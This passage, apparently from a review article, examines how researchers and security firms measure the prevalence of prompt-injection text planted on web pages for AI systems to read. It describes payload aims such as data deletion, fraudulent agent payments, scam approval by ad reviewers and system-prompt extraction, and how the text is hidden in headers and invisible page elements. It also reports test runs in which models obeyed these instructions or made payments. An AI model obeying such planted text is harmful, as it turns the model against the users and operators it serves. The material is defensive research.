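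404 Media's *Google Search Really Has Gotten Worse, Researchers Find* quotes the study as saying that most high-ranking reviews used affiliate marketing, and that "significant amounts" were outright spam. Honest reviewers can also earn commission, so using the share of reviews with affiliate marketing as a spam rate would overcount spam, just as treating every llms.txt file as an attack would overcount attacks.

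### How the choice of queries sets the result

Leontiadis and colleagues built their list of 218 queries from a single query, a drug's name plus the words "no prescription", which they chose because it returned many infected sites. They visited those sites while posing as a search crawler, collected the drug-related phrases on the pages and reduced them to 48 distinct queries. They searched for these over several weeks, found 371 infected sites and drew the final list from the phrases on those sites.

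This method finds infected sites efficiently, but it selects the searches that attackers were trying to capture. The researchers knew that one starting query might lead them to only one campaign, so they checked pharmacy spam in a separate collection of emails and found that their queries covered every drug named there. That was good evidence that they had covered the products on sale, but it could not show that the queries were typical of what people type when they look for medical information.

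They also compared the main list with two others. One combined "no prescription" with each of 9,000 drug names from the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA). The other consisted of 1,179 queries from the visitor records of infected websites. The table gives the share of result addresses in each category, with results for the main list from the same period.

| Type of result | FDA drug names | Main list, same period | Visitor records | Main list, same period |
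|---|---|---|---|---|
| Infected sites | 24.7% | 43.7% | 35.6% | 49.3% |
| Blog and forum spam | 25.4% | 18.6% | 26.3% | 17.8% |
| Unlicensed pharmacies | 6.7% | 8.2% | 6.1% | 6.5% |
| Health information | 12.7% | 2.8% | 4.9% | 2.4% |
| Legitimate pharmacies | 0.5% | 0.03% | 0.1% | 0.02% |
| Uncategorized | 30.1% | 26.7% | 27.2% | 24.0% |

The main list gave an infection share nearly twice as high as the FDA list. The researchers noted that the FDA list includes many drugs that online pharmacies seldom sell. Attackers had little reason to target those searches, and more of the results were ordinary health pages.

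The longer list of queries also missed many infected domains. The FDA queries found 1,919 and the main list of 218 queries found 1,337, but only 403 domains appeared in both sets of results. The FDA queries, though far more numerous, had therefore missed 70% of the domains that the main list found. Applying capture–recapture to this overlap gave an estimate of 6,367 infected domains, and the comparison with the visitor-record queries gave 4,788. For pharmacies, the same two comparisons gave estimates of 2,523 and 795. Leontiadis and colleagues offered these only as first approximations, since some sites were easier to find than others and sites came and went during the study.

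People searching for drugs without a prescription may want the kind of site that the researchers counted as abusive. In their follow-up, *A Nearly Four-Year Longitudinal Study of Search-Engine Poisoning*, Leontiadis, Moore and Christin (2014) divided the 218 queries by apparent intent. Of these, 26 suggested an illegal purchase, 75 were harmless, such as searches for side effects, and 117 were ambiguous. Redirecting sites were the most common type of result in all three groups. Illicit searches alone therefore did not explain the high overall figure, although every query concerned drugs.

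A fixed list of queries, drawn up months in advance, can also easily miss attacks that follow the news. *deSEO* (John, Yu and colleagues, 2011) studied attackers who hacked legitimate sites and used them to spread malware through large numbers of fake pages about whatever people were currently searching for. One such attack involved more than 5,000 domains and attracted over 81,000 visits.

Researchers would need to know what AI systems search for to apply query sampling to AI-directed text. An assistant often rewrites a user's question before searching, and a coding agent may look up error messages that few people would type. A list of popular human searches could therefore miss much of what agents read. A list built from known attacks, like the one for pharmacies, would find more planted text but overstate the typical risk.

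### When planted text doesn't need to rank

Search spam has to rank well because it depends on people clicking. *GEOHunter* (2026) notes that generative engine optimization (GEO), the practice of shaping content so that AI search tools will use it in their answers, has the same aim as search spam but works differently. To raise a page's rank, spammers typically have to run or hack websites and build links to them.

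An instruction to an AI system can take effect only when the system reads it. A page's search ranking is irrelevant if a user asks an assistant to summarise that particular page, or if a crawler collects it for training. Samples of search results therefore don't measure either case.

Ranking matters when an agent finds its own sources through search. Both attackers in the campaigns that Zscaler documented first raised their sites' rankings, so well-chosen queries might have found those sites. Such queries could miss text that nobody has promoted. If search results contained instructions at the same rate as Common Crawl, the 13,952 results that Leontiadis and colleagues collected each day would usually include none. Repeating the searches would add little, since many of the same pages appear day after day. A study of this size would be informative only if planted text were far more common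 in its search results than on the web as a whole.

A search result can also carry text that the site's owner never wrote. Wu, Xue and colleagues (2024), in *Reflected Search Poisoning for Illicit Promotion*, examined a technique that puts promotional text into search results under the names of reputable sites, without the continuous hacking that earlier methods required. They found that attackers had used it to abuse tens of thousands of high-ranking websites, and that it affected all four search engines they studied. Counting hosts in such a study measures how many sites' reputations were exploited, but does little to show how many attackers there are. The same is true of counting sites where visitors leave instructions in comments or marketplace listings.

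According to *GEOHunter*, existing audits of AI search examine which sources the tools cite in their answers, and measure properties such as the credibility of those sources or the share of malicious addresses among them. Citations are closer to a measure of exposure than a list of search results is, because the AI system has selected the pages itself. But they are incomplete, because a system may read a page without citing it, and an instruction planted on that page could still affect the answer.

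### Tracking changes over several years

The follow-up by Leontiadis and colleagues covered April 2010 to September 2013. It shows how hard it is to compare measurements over time, even with the same list of queries. They analyzed 1.6 million search results from November 2010 onwards, of which 38.8% were actively redirecting. The daily share ranged from 8.7% to 61.7%. It rose from around 30% in late 2010 to a peak of nearly 60% in late 2012, then fell.

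During this period, Google restricted the service the researchers used to collect results. They could run only 64 of the 218 queries a day on average, and received 16 to 32 results per query instead of 64. Lower positions can have different infection rates, so a direct comparison would have mixed real changes with the effects of the shorter lists.

They dealt with this by thinning the older data. For each earlier day, they sampled queries with about the same mix of illicit, harmless and ambiguous searches as the later data. They then kept each result with a probability equal to the share of its appearances that were in the top 32 positions, so a result that had ranked there half the time had a 50% chance of being kept. This made the periods more comparable but discarded most of the older results.

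In April 2012 they also improved their crawler so that it could recognise redirections that relied on cookies, the small files that websites store in a visitor's browser. Some of the increase after that date may therefore reflect better detection. The fall in 2013 might reflect attackers switching to methods that the crawler could not detect.

The researchers could test this possibility because they had saved the first 200 lines of each page's code. They had requested every page twice, once as a search crawler and once as an ordinary browser. In February 2014 they submitted 213,705 distinct samples to VirusTotal, a service that checks material with many malware detectors. It flagged 19.5% of the results they could not classify. The flagged results never exceeded 7% of all results in 2013, while active redirections had fallen by about 20 percentage points. Undetected attacks could explain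 some of the decline but probably not most of it, unless VirusTotal also missed many of them.

Researchers who study AI-directed text in Common Crawl can search old crawls again whenever they learn of a new wording, because the archive keeps the pages. With samples of live search results, they can do this only if somebody saved the pages at the time.

Common Crawl runs monthly, so it can miss text that disappears quickly. Leontiadis and colleagues found that an infected site kept appearing and redirecting for a median of 19 days, and that a third lasted five days or less. If planted instructions were equally short-lived, a crawler that visited a page once every 30 days would have at most a one-in-six chance of catching one that lasted five days. It would record one that lasted a year about twelve times. A single monthly crawl therefore underrepresents short campaigns, and adding up crawls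 without removing repeats gives too much weight to text that site owners leave in place.

How long cases last also affects how a trend looks. The median time to clean up an infection fell from about 30 days in 2010 to about 15 in late 2013, but the number of distinct infections rose considerably. When cases last half as long, twice as many new ones can occur while the number present on a given day stays the same. Attempts to plant AI-directed text could likewise become more frequent while the amount present on a given day stays steady.

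### Cheap filters and costly checks

In *All Your iFRAMEs Point to Us* (2008), Niels Provos and colleagues at Google studied web pages that install malware on a visitor's computer. Their full test took too much computing to run on every page, so they first ran a lightweight filter over pages from Google's index. They then opened each suspicious page in a browser on a virtual machine while software monitored it for signs of infection.

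In such a two-stage funnel, a page enters the final count only if both stages detect it. If the filter's recall is r₁, and the check confirms a share r₂ of the genuine cases that reach it, the recall of the whole funnel is

r = r₁ × r₂.

If a filter catches 80% of malicious pages and a check confirms 90% of those, the funnel finds 72% of malicious pages. A more careful check can raise this to 80% at most, because it never receives the pages that the filter rejected.

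The filter also determines how many pages need further checking. At the false-alarm rate of Ntoulas and colleagues' best spam classifier, a scan of 1.2 billion pages would wrongly flag about 16 million clean pages. An automated check might handle that many, but human reviewers could not. A search for characteristic phrases flags far fewer pages, so people have been able to review the results.

Filters can also work on groups of pages. After studying one large search-poisoning attack in detail, John and colleagues built a system that detects such attacks automatically, and used it to identify several malicious campaigns in datasets with hundreds of billions of web addresses. The attacks they studied left many fake pages on many hacked sites, but an instruction added to a single existing page leaves no comparable pattern.

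The second stage is harder. Malware changes the computer that opens the page, so researchers can check for that change. The redirections in the pharmacy studies were observable too. Planted instructions have no equivalent test, because their effect depends on the model, the task and the form in which the page arrives. When Khodayari and colleagues tested the instructions they had found, models followed them in only 1.6% of runs. Counting only instructions with a visible effect would have excluded most of the text the researchers confirmed by reading, and a new model might give a different result on the same pages.

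Researchers have therefore used rules about what the text says or does on the page, and they disagree about purpose and definitions, as spam labellers did. Filtering in stages still reduces the work, but the resulting count includes text that qualifies as an instruction whether or not any AI system would obey it.

Someone also has to examine what the first stage rejected, whatever the second stage measures. In the four-year pharmacy study, Leontiadis and colleagues looked up 45,213 results from 2013 that their rules had left unclassified, using the Internet Archive's stored copies of web pages. They found copies of 41,547, and 14,993 of these contained drug-related terms. The researchers took this as a strong sign that some of the unclassified results were abusive, since their rules had already separated out the known legitimate pharmacies and health sites. The drug searches left a small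 set of unclassified results in which abuse was common, but a scan of a whole archive for AI-directed text would not.

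## Scans of web archives for instructions to AI systems

Khodayari and colleagues searched for AI-directed text with a method much like the malware funnel. For results published in April 2026, they used a list of phrases as a fast filter on about half of Common Crawl's October 2025 archive, then checked whatever it flagged more slowly. Google's researchers and the security company Signals Corps have searched Common Crawl's archives from other months. The published counts range from two websites to 12,075 instructions, although all of them come from Common Crawl.

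### The phrase list and the checks

Khodayari and colleagues assigned the archive's files in turn to 50 parallel workers and stopped each worker at 25 million addresses. The 1.2 billion addresses held about 220 terabytes, which took four weeks to process. The sample was systematic, not random, but this would bias the result only if the order of the files were related to their content, which seems unlikely.

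The researchers searched for a list of phrases because they judged that machine-learning detectors would take too much computation to run on more than a billion pages. They collected known phrases from research papers, industry reports and published demonstrations, and identified recurring structures, such as cancelling earlier instructions, changing the model's role or asking for confidential text. They then generated variants by swapping in other verbs, objects and identities. The final list had 3,963 indicators. The standard Aho–Corasick text-search algorithm looks for all of them in one pass, so a longer list adds little to the running time.

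Keyword lists need a lot of tuning, as Common Crawl's analysts found when they searched llms.txt files for gambling spam. Their first list matched the word "slot" in appointment slots, a halftime slot at the Super Bowl, the surname of a football manager and the name of a Danish castle. Three rounds of tightening reduced the share of flagged files from 2.02% to 0.96%, so more than half of the original matches were probably false.

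Khodayari and colleagues used six rules to remove false matches such as tutorials. Software first saved 1,000 characters of context around each match, its position in the response and the containing element's type, then grouped similar matches. The first rule accepted every match in a response header. The second had reviewers read a random sample of 1,000 groups to identify recurring kinds of harmless match. The third applied the labels from that sample to other matches with the same surrounding markup, URL parameters and site topic. The fourth had reviewers sort the unresolved matches by domain and topic and open representative pages in a browser. The fifth gave priority to text that seemed concealed or that explicitly addressed language models. The sixth had reviewers read each match still unresolved and decide whether it worked as an instruction to an automated system.

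Two reviewers each took half of the work, and the team cross-checked 200 entries from each half. They settled disagreements by discussion but published no agreement rate, so readers cannot calculate a kappa for their labels. The third rule could also have introduced errors, because a wrong label in the initial sample would have spread to similar matches that nobody read.

The 43% precision in Common Crawl overstates the phrase list's accuracy, because 5,408 of the 12,075 confirmed instances were in headers and were confirmed automatically. Without them, 6,667 of 22,452 matches were genuine, or about 30%. Of the 999 hosts where the phrases appeared, only 285 (29%) had a confirmed instruction.

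Accepting header matches without reading them looks safe, because all of them were in non-standard fields whose names refer to AI, language models or bots. If the phrases also occurred in headers by accident, some matches would have been in ordinary fields.

### Rates, and how far a few hosts move them

The confirmed cases amount to about one page in 124,000 (8 per million) and one host in 87,000 (11 per million). Khodayari and colleagues call the practice widespread, which fits the absolute numbers better than these rates. The rates exclude the 3,312 instances from Censys and Shodan. Nearly all matches from those two sources passed the checks, but about three quarters were in headers.

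The page rate depends heavily on a few sites. Five of the ten most common templates each appeared on only one or two hosts, and together they covered roughly 3,400 pages. Nearly all of these pages must have come from Common Crawl, because Censys and Shodan supplied barely more than one page per host. Excluding those hosts (at most six) would reduce the page rate from 8 pages per million to about 5, but would hardly change the host rate.

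Host counts in the combined collection can overstate the number of independent sources, because half of the hosts may reflect one decision. The template that demands endless repetition was on 1,018 of the 2,042 hosts. One header field appeared on 1,017 hosts with almost the same number of instances, so a single operator or piece of software probably added the same header everywhere. At least 733 of these hosts came only from Censys and Shodan.

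The 285 hosts found in Common Crawl are better evidence, though still a small number. If they were a random sample, sampling error alone would leave the rate uncertain between about 10 and 13 per million. The search also covered only half of the archive, so any given page had about an even chance of being included. It could easily miss a host with the text on a single page, but was much less likely to miss one that sends the text in a header with every page.

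Text on one or two pages is typical of comments. Khodayari and colleagues sorted the Common Crawl cases by who had written them:

| Who added the text | Instances | Pages | Hosts |
|---|---|---|---|
| The site's operator | 9,731 | 7,491 | 179 |
| Contributors, such as employers posting job advertisements | 2,124 | 2,058 | 25 |
| Visitors, in comments and forum posts | 220 | 127 | 81 |

Visitors wrote less than 2% of the instances, but their text was on 28% of the affected hosts. These cases matter more for security than you would expect from their number, because a visitor can put text on a site that readers already trust, while an operator's instruction affects only systems that come to the operator's site.

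The affected domains are mostly obscure. Rates were low among the top 10,000 domains in Tranco, a public popularity ranking, and rose sharply beyond rank 100,000. Some categories, including job listings, web hosting and shopping, had higher rates even among popular domains. An agent that fetched 1,000 random pages from the archive each day would encounter a confirmed instruction about once every four months. Agents don't choose pages at random, and one that mostly visited popular sites would probably encounter fewer, unless it worked on something like job applications.

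### What the phrase list leaves out

Khodayari and colleagues advise defenders to target the 54 templates that account for 95% of instances. They also advise looking first for commands to drop the current task, which appear in 99% of instances.

The 99% figure largely reflects the search method. Most of the published examples behind the phrase list tell a model to disregard its instructions, so a search for such phrases will mainly return text that does the same. Text that steers a model less directly, by praising a product or adding a false fact, was unlikely to match. The researchers say that their findings describe the text they collected and don't rule out subtler methods elsewhere. A defence built around the 54 templates would work well on similar text, but simple filters already catch it.

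The instructions in the collection are concentrated in a few templates, but the search method probably exaggerates this concentration. Software grouped two instructions into one template when they shared more than three quarters of their significant words. Of the 363 resulting templates, 144 occurred only once. A search based on a fixed list is most likely to miss unusual wordings, so the true number of rare templates must be higher.

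The phrases are in English, so they also miss instructions written in other languages. Of the llms.txt files that Common Crawl collected, 26% were in other languages. The share of instructions missed could be smaller than that, because people may well address AI systems in English on pages in another language, but nobody has measured it.

### What the instructions ask for

Khodayari and colleagues used a language model to group these instructions by meaning, and two researchers labelled each group by its intended purpose. They developed the categories from the material and allowed more than one label. The counts below cover all three sources.

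| Purpose | Instances | Hosts |
|---|---|---|
| Disrupting the system or degrading its output | 8,894 | 1,864 |
| Restricting reuse of content or personal data | 4,093 | 1,795 |
| Exposing automated visitors | 3,096 | 245 |
| Overriding instructions, with no clear aim | 2,632 | 121 |
| Promoting a person, product or source | 1,521 | 139 |
| Extracting confidential data | 13 | 10 |

The researchers class disruption as offensive and restricting reuse as defensive, but at least 1,617 of the 2,042 hosts in the collection must carry both labels. Only 653 hosts had more than one instruction, so on at least 964 hosts a single instruction received both labels. These site owners apparently ask for nonsense to protect their content, which supports Unit 42's milder view of such requests.

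The disruptive and defensive instructions mainly target crawlers and scrapers. The second-largest group targets AI search tools and is meant to influence which products or sources they recommend. In this group too, a few sites contribute many of the instances. Demands that the system cite the page as an authority appear 542 times, but on only 2 hosts. Requests for positive reviews are spread more widely, with 502 instances on 85 hosts. Another 48 instances, on 23 hosts, promote a job candidate to hiring software.

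Clearly harmful aims are rare. The collection has 157 instances that imitate destructive computer commands and 13 requests for confidential data, 9 of them only for the developer's hidden instructions to the model. Together with all the promotional text, these make up at most 11% of the instances. The commands and data requests mainly target customer-support agents, which may have access to customer records or payment systems, so one success could do more damage than thousands of requests for random numbers.

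### Where the text sits

About half of all instances were in response headers. Another 1,996 were in structured data, 675 in code comments, and 221 in metadata. Much of the metadata was for link previews, so the text could reach a system that never opens the page. These totals include 284 instances in files for automated visitors, such as site maps.

Khodayari and colleagues also report that 53% of instances were in headers or near the start of the page, and describe this as a strategy to get them read early. But headers alone account for 51%, and site owners may have chosen them just because a server setting can add one to every page.

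The remaining 4,608 instances were in ordinary page elements. In January 2026, the team loaded the live pages in a browser to check whether a person could see this text. About a third of it was already gone. Of the 2,939 instances still in place, the team classified 2,703 (92%) as hidden. The most common reason was low contrast with the background, followed by an overlapping element, a position outside the visible area, and very small text.

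Some of the text counted as hidden may be readable, because the researchers included any text whose contrast with the background was below 4.5 to 1, the usual minimum in accessibility guidelines. Plenty of pale grey text on ordinary websites falls below that limit. Of the 2,397 instances with low contrast, many also had other signs of hiding, and the published totals don't show how many were counted for contrast alone. According to the paper, people can't see about 87% of all instances. That figure depends much less on the contrast limit, because most of those instances are headers, comments and other data that browsers never display.

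### How long the text stays

To estimate how long the text lasts, Khodayari and colleagues looked up the affected Common Crawl pages in the Internet Archive. They searched for copies from 3, 6 and 12 months before the October 2025 crawl and found them for 89% to 95% of pages. Of the pages with copies, 93% already had an instruction 3 months earlier, 77% had one 6 months earlier and 66% had one 12 months earlier. They conclude that the text is highly durable.

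These figures trace back only pages that still had the text in October 2025, so they omit instructions removed before then. This can overstate how long planted instructions last. Suppose that every month 100 pages gain an instruction that lasts one month, and 10 pages gain one that lasts two years. At any time, 100 pages would have the short-lived kind and 240 the long-lived kind. Looking back three months, researchers would find the text already present on 210 of those 340 pages, or 62%, even though only 9% of planted instructions last that long.

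The live check in January 2026 showed that only about 64% of the text in ordinary page elements was still in place roughly three months after the crawl. This figure and the 93% cover different text, since the live check left out headers and other invisible data, which may stay in place longer. Still, the 93% is a poor guide to how long a newly planted instruction will last.

The backward figures can't show growth either. About a third of the archived pages gained their text in the year before the crawl, but the number of pages that lost theirs in that year is unknown. Large sites also dominate both comparisons. One owner who kept the same template on a thousand pages would add a thousand cases of text that lasted.

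### Whether models follow what the scan found

In Khodayari and colleagues' 5,200 test runs, small models followed the planted instruction most often. Reviewers read every response and also recorded whether the model pointed out the injection.

| Models | Runs | Followed the instruction | Flagged the injection | Failed with an error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Small (3 models) | 1,200 | 4.2% | 4.8% | 16.2% |
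| Medium (5 models) | 2,000 | 0.6% | 20.7% | 14.2% |
| Large (3 models) | 1,200 | 1.2% | 13.8% | 12.0% |
| Closed, size unpublished (2 models) | 800 | 0.6% | 25.1% | 3.9% |

Small models reading plain text account for about 24 of the 81 cases in which a model followed an instruction, although they were used in only 300 of the runs. Khodayari and colleagues think plain text is riskier because it removes the signs that a passage was hidden. The full markup shows when an instruction is in a comment or in invisible text, so a model that receives it may give the instruction less weight.

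Failed runs explain only part of the difference between formats. Excluding them would raise the rate for raw responses from 0.2% to about 0.3%, still far below the 3.9% for plain text. However, long pages caused the most failures among small models, which were also the most likely to obey, so the completed runs overrepresent the more resistant models.

The plain-text rate may in turn be too low for instructions that reach the model, because it includes pages whose instruction was in a header or code comment and never reached it. If half of the 100 instructions never reached the model, for example, the rate for the others would be nearly 8%.

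In six runs, a model warned about the planted instruction but followed it anyway, in one case by switching to German.

The large number of runs makes the results look more precise than they are. All 13 models read the same 100 instructions, so a few unusually effective instructions could account for much of the total. The researchers also tested only two closed models, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and one from ByteDance, and none from Anthropic or Google.

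In October 2026, Andrews tested three of Anthropic's Claude models on more realistic tasks than summarising, placing test headers where the models would find them while running in Claude Code, a programming agent. The models noticed the headers during everyday tasks, such as checking whether a site was online, but by default did not act on them. When the user's request told them to follow the site's directions, they did so in 7 of 9 runs. Nine runs are too few for a reliable rate, but the difference suggests that the user's wording can matter more than the planted text.

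Purpose-built attacks have succeeded more often than the instructions in these archives. Andrews cites Anthropic's 2025 tests of a browser agent, in which attacks succeeded 23.6% of the time without the company's protections and 11.2% with them. The low success rate of the collected instructions is therefore due as much to their crudeness, since most were one-line commands, as to the models' defences.

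### Google's repeated scan

Google's threat-intelligence researchers, who also published their results in April 2026, first searched Common Crawl pages for common injection phrases. Google's Gemini model then classified the intent of each suspicious passage and judged whether it belonged to the page's subject or seemed out of place. Finally, people reviewed the results.

The middle stage can handle far more matches than human readers can, and its question works well for removing tutorials, where the suspicious phrase fits the subject. Each stage can miss genuine cases, though, and the researchers published no recall figures for any of them. Gemini also reads text written to manipulate models like it. Khodayari and colleagues mention this risk as one reason to be cautious about using language models as detectors, and Google's researchers don't say how they guarded against it.

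They sorted the results into pranks, helpful guidance, search promotion, attempts to deter AI agents, and malicious text, which they divided into data theft and destruction. Like Khodayari and colleagues, they found few attempts at data theft, and those they found were simple. One was plainly a site owner's experiment. They saw no significant use of the more advanced techniques that security researchers had published in 2025. They also found several sites with commands meant to delete the files of anyone using an AI assistant, but thought the commands were unlikely to work.

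The researchers repeated the scan on several crawls and reported that the malicious category grew by 32% between November 2025 and February 2026. They published no counts for any category. A rise from 25 cases to 33 and one from 2,500 to 3,300 are both 32%, but the first could easily be chance. If the cases were independent, the earlier crawl would need about 90 for a 32% rise to stand out from ordinary variation. Templates repeated across many pages would raise that number.

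A single 32% rise over three months is weak evidence of a trend, partly because the crawls themselves change. Google puts their size at 2 to 3 billion pages each and doesn't say whether the 32% accounts for differences in size. One large site entering the archive could also produce much of the rise. An upward trend is still plausible, and Google expects attacks to become more common as agents become more capable and attackers automate their work.

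Khodayari and colleagues cite the rise as a sign that AI-directed instructions may have become more common since their October 2025 snapshot. But Google's figure covers only malicious text, a small part of the researchers' own collection. Protective notices and pranks could have grown faster, or declined, without affecting it.

### Response headers and llms.txt files

Signals Corps published two scans in October 2026. It sells software for checking and controlling AI agents, so it benefits when customers think hostile text is common, although its published counts are low.

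Andrews searched 217 million responses, a tenth of Common Crawl's September 2026 crawl. Of the 7,959 sites with a header for AI systems, 7,271 only pointed to another resource, usually an llms.txt file. Other headers contained protests or recorded whether the server had classified its visitor as a bot. Thirty of the sites (0.4%) had injection attempts, and 22 of those were pranks. A few of the rest were requests for real actions, which only an agent with access to a command line or database could carry out.

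The scan also shows why a header's name alone is a poor indicator of its purpose. Andrews found 283 header names aimed at AI systems. Another 1,709 sites had headers that matched AI-related keywords but were meant for something else, and a detector that relied on names would have wrongly flagged 910 of them. Even if that detector found all 7,959 real cases, only about 90% of what it flagged would be addressed to AI, and only about 0.3% would be injection attempts.

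A week later, Signals Corps reported injection attempts in two of the llms.txt responses from 113,457 sites in Common Crawl. Common Crawl had found four genuine cases in its own analysis of 584,107 such files. The rates are about 18 per million sites and 7 per million files, but the counts are too small for the difference to mean much. The first rate could be anywhere from about 2 to 64 per million, and the second from about 2 to 18. Both analyses drew on the same archive, so they may have counted some of the same files.

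Both rates leave out sites that have no llms.txt file. Common Crawl recorded an outcome for 4.9 million requested addresses, and only 11.7% of the sampled addresses returned a text file. Its four cases come to less than one per million of all the hosts it tried.

### Why the counts differ

| Scan | Frame | Unit | What counts | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Khodayari and colleagues | 1.2 billion addresses from October 2025 | Instances, pages, hosts | Listed phrases that work as instructions to an automated system | 12,075 instances, 9,676 pages, 285 hosts |
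| Google | Several crawls, November 2025 to February 2026 | Not stated | Text with known phrases that Gemini and then people judged malicious | 32% rise, no counts |
| Andrews | 217 million responses from September 2026 | Sites | Headers aimed at AI systems, and injection attempts among them | 7,959 sites, 30 with attempts |
| Signals Corps | llms.txt responses of 113,457 sites | Sites | Injection attempts | 2 sites |
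| Common Crawl | 584,107 llms.txt files from July 2026 | Files | Typical injection phrases that proved genuine on reading | 4 files |

Much of the gap between 12,075 and 30 arises because Khodayari and colleagues counted instances, while Andrews counted sites. Site operators wrote most of the instances that Khodayari and colleagues confirmed in Common Crawl, and those 9,731 instances came from only 179 hosts. Not all of these hosts used headers, so fewer than 179 did. Khodayari and colleagues also searched about 5.5 times as many responses as Andrews. The site counts needn't differ by the same factor, because sites that send the same header with every page would tend to appear in the smaller sample too, but 30 sites and fewer than 179 hosts are compatible. Most header instructions in both studies used the same field name, which appeared on 24 of Andrews's 30 sites and in more than four fifths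 of the header instances that Khodayari and colleagues found.

Where a scan looks also affects how much checking its matches need and what it misses. Headers and llms.txt files are meant for software, so almost any AI-directed text there is easy to recognise. Ordinary page text contains far more discussion of prompt injection, and only about 30% of the matches outside headers passed the checks. A scan of headers alone avoids most of this checking, but it misses everything written by visitors and contributors, who don't control the server's headers. Their text was on 106 of the 285 hosts.

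Definitions explain less of the difference than the labels suggest. Andrews and Khodayari and colleagues both count pranks as injection attempts. Google's malicious category is much narrower. The closest match to it in Khodayari and colleagues' data is their figures for imitation commands and requests for confidential data, which total 170 instances on at most 34 hosts. These figures include results from Censys and Shodan, so even they can't be converted into a rate for the archive. Unit 42's figures come from the company's own telemetry rather than an archive.

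## Security-company telemetry, reported cases and small collections

Security companies' products and scanners keep records, called telemetry, of the pages, files and messages they handle. Several companies have searched their telemetry for AI-directed text. Their reports are good evidence of what people plant and why, but rarely include the number of pages searched, which is needed to calculate prevalence. Job applications and conference papers come in collections small enough to search completely, and researchers have published counts for both.

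### What Unit 42 found

In March 2026, Unit 42 published a classification of the instructions in its telemetry. It ranked them by the harm they could do if an AI system obeyed them, whether or not anyone had seen one succeed.

| Severity | What the text is for |
|---|---|
| Low | Getting irrelevant or very long output, or keeping scrapers away |
| Medium | Getting a favourable judgement of a job candidate or business, or making an assistant refuse to process the page |
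| High | Getting a scam approved, promoting a phishing site, or triggering a payment |
| Critical | Deleting data, crashing systems, or extracting confidential information |

The most common aims were to produce irrelevant output (28.6%), destroy data (14.2%) and get past automated content moderation (9.5%). Unit 42 found that authors most often left the text in plain view (37.8% of cases). The next most common methods were placing it in HTML attributes, which browsers mostly don't display, and hiding it with styling rules. In 85.2% of cases, authors tried to persuade the model through social engineering, such as posing as an administrator or presenting the request as a compliance check.

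Unit 42 does not say how many pages it examined, how it chose them or how many contained instructions. It also does not say whether its percentages for aims are shares of pages or of individual instructions. If it rounded them in the usual way, there must have been at least 325 pages or instructions in total, so the collection was probably not tiny. But the percentages would be the same whether 325 cases came from a million pages or 10 billion. The finding that 73.2% of the affected addresses ended in .com is also hard to interpret without details of the pages examined. It would suggest a higher risk on .com sites only if they made up less than 73.2% of those pages.

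If the percentages count instructions, a single page could change them a lot. In December 2025, Unit 42 reported a page advertising military-style glasses with a fake discount and invented customer comments. Hidden text on the page made 24 separate attempts to get an AI ad reviewer to approve the scam. With a total of 325, those attempts would be most of the 31 cases aimed at content moderation. Unit 42 believes this was the first reported real attempt of its kind, and knows of no confirmed case in which such an attempt has fooled an ad reviewer in actual use.

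### Cases from other companies

A similar search in 2024 had found no serious attacks. Securelist's *What is prompt injection?* describes how researchers at the security company Kaspersky looked for common phrases through public search engines and in the company's own collections of scam pages and emails. Vumetric's *Who uses LLM prompt injection attacks IRL?* (2024) summarised the results that August, attributing most of them to job seekers and people protesting against generative AI.

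Just under 1,000 pages contained the phrases. Kaspersky's researchers sorted the pages they judged to be injections into four uses: promoting job applicants, advertising products, protesting against AI, and mocking suspected bots on social media. They did not publish how many pages they judged to be injections. They found no malicious use in the scam pages or emails, but they did not give the sizes of those collections, so readers can't use the rule of three to calculate an upper limit on its rate.

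By 2026, Unit 42 and others had found scam pages with instructions for AI systems, so malicious use has probably grown. But part of the apparent change comes from how companies label the text. Kaspersky's researchers treated a command to delete all the files on a computer as a joke, because they thought it naive to imagine a language model having both web access and full control of a computer. Unit 42 classes such commands as critical. Programming agents now often have enough access to do real damage, which makes the stricter label more reasonable, although the people who write these commands may still be joking.

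*10 Indirect Prompt Injection Payloads Caught in the Wild* (Sewani, April 2026) describes ten live sites that the security company Forcepoint found by searching its telemetry for four common phrases. Two of the payloads were meant to obtain money through AI agents, one to delete files and one to obtain a secret key. Others look much milder. One was a copyright notice with an instruction to write a poem instead of an answer, and another was an instruction to credit the site's author in AI summaries. A third was labelled as a joke in the site's code, but Sewani interprets the label as cover for an attack.

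Sewani suggests that templates shared between sites are a sign of organised tooling. Ordinary copying could explain them just as well, since Kaspersky found that the best-known injection phrase was already a popular meme in 2024. Help Net Security's *Indirect prompt injection is taking hold in the wild* reports that neither Forcepoint nor Google found sophisticated, coordinated campaigns.

The payment scam that Zscaler reported in July 2026 comes closer to one. The fake software documentation contained instructions for agents to buy a licence for about $3, and Zscaler found ten code repositories from the same attacker, each linking to a similar site. The company then built an agent with browsing and payment tools and no spending limit, and ran it with 26 language models in an isolated test environment. Four made the payment: two versions of Meta's Llama and two of Google's Gemini.

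Zscaler tested the same 26 models on the second campaign, which imitated a cryptocurrency service. None accepted the fake site when the agent could compare it with the real one. Without the real site, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 accepted the fake when it appeared among other sources, and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5 accepted it when it was the only source. Neither test involved a real victim, though Zscaler describes the results as "measurable real-world impact".

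OECD's *AI Agents Manipulated by Hidden Web Prompts to Make Fraudulent Payments* (2026), a later AI-generated entry in a public incident database, states that the campaigns caused unauthorised payments and financial losses, although Zscaler had reported no such losses. The attacker's cryptocurrency wallet had received money, but SC Media reports that none of the payments matched the amount the site requested. An incident count based on such entries would include a laboratory result as a theft.

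The companies' cases also overlap. One site with a request for agents to send money is in both Unit 42's and Forcepoint's lists, and a fake running-shoe shop is in both Unit 42's and Zscaler's. Adding up the lists would count these sites twice. Capture–recapture, which estimates a total from the overlap between lists, would not help much because the companies chose which examples to publish.

### Why telemetry gives a skewed picture

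A company's telemetry depends on who its customers are and what they visit. Security scanners also tend to examine suspicious pages, such as suspected scams, more closely. This could explain why data destruction makes up 14.2% of Unit 42's cases, while commands that imitate data destruction make up only about 1% of the instances Khodayari and colleagues confirmed. If the two collections were otherwise comparable, destructive text would have to be about 16 times as likely as other AI-directed text to enter Unit 42's collection. Differences in definitions and counting units probably explain some of the gap.

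New kinds of cases are more likely to reach the public. A new way to steal money is more newsworthy than another request for nonsense, and Unit 42 emphasises aims that nobody had documented before. Companies also have a commercial reason to present the threat as growing. Unit 42, Forcepoint and Zscaler all follow their findings with products or services that protect customers. This incentive doesn't make the cases false, and Kaspersky, which also sells security software, concluded in 2024 that the more serious threats were largely theoretical. But it is a reason to give more weight to the pages themselves than to words such as "weaponized".

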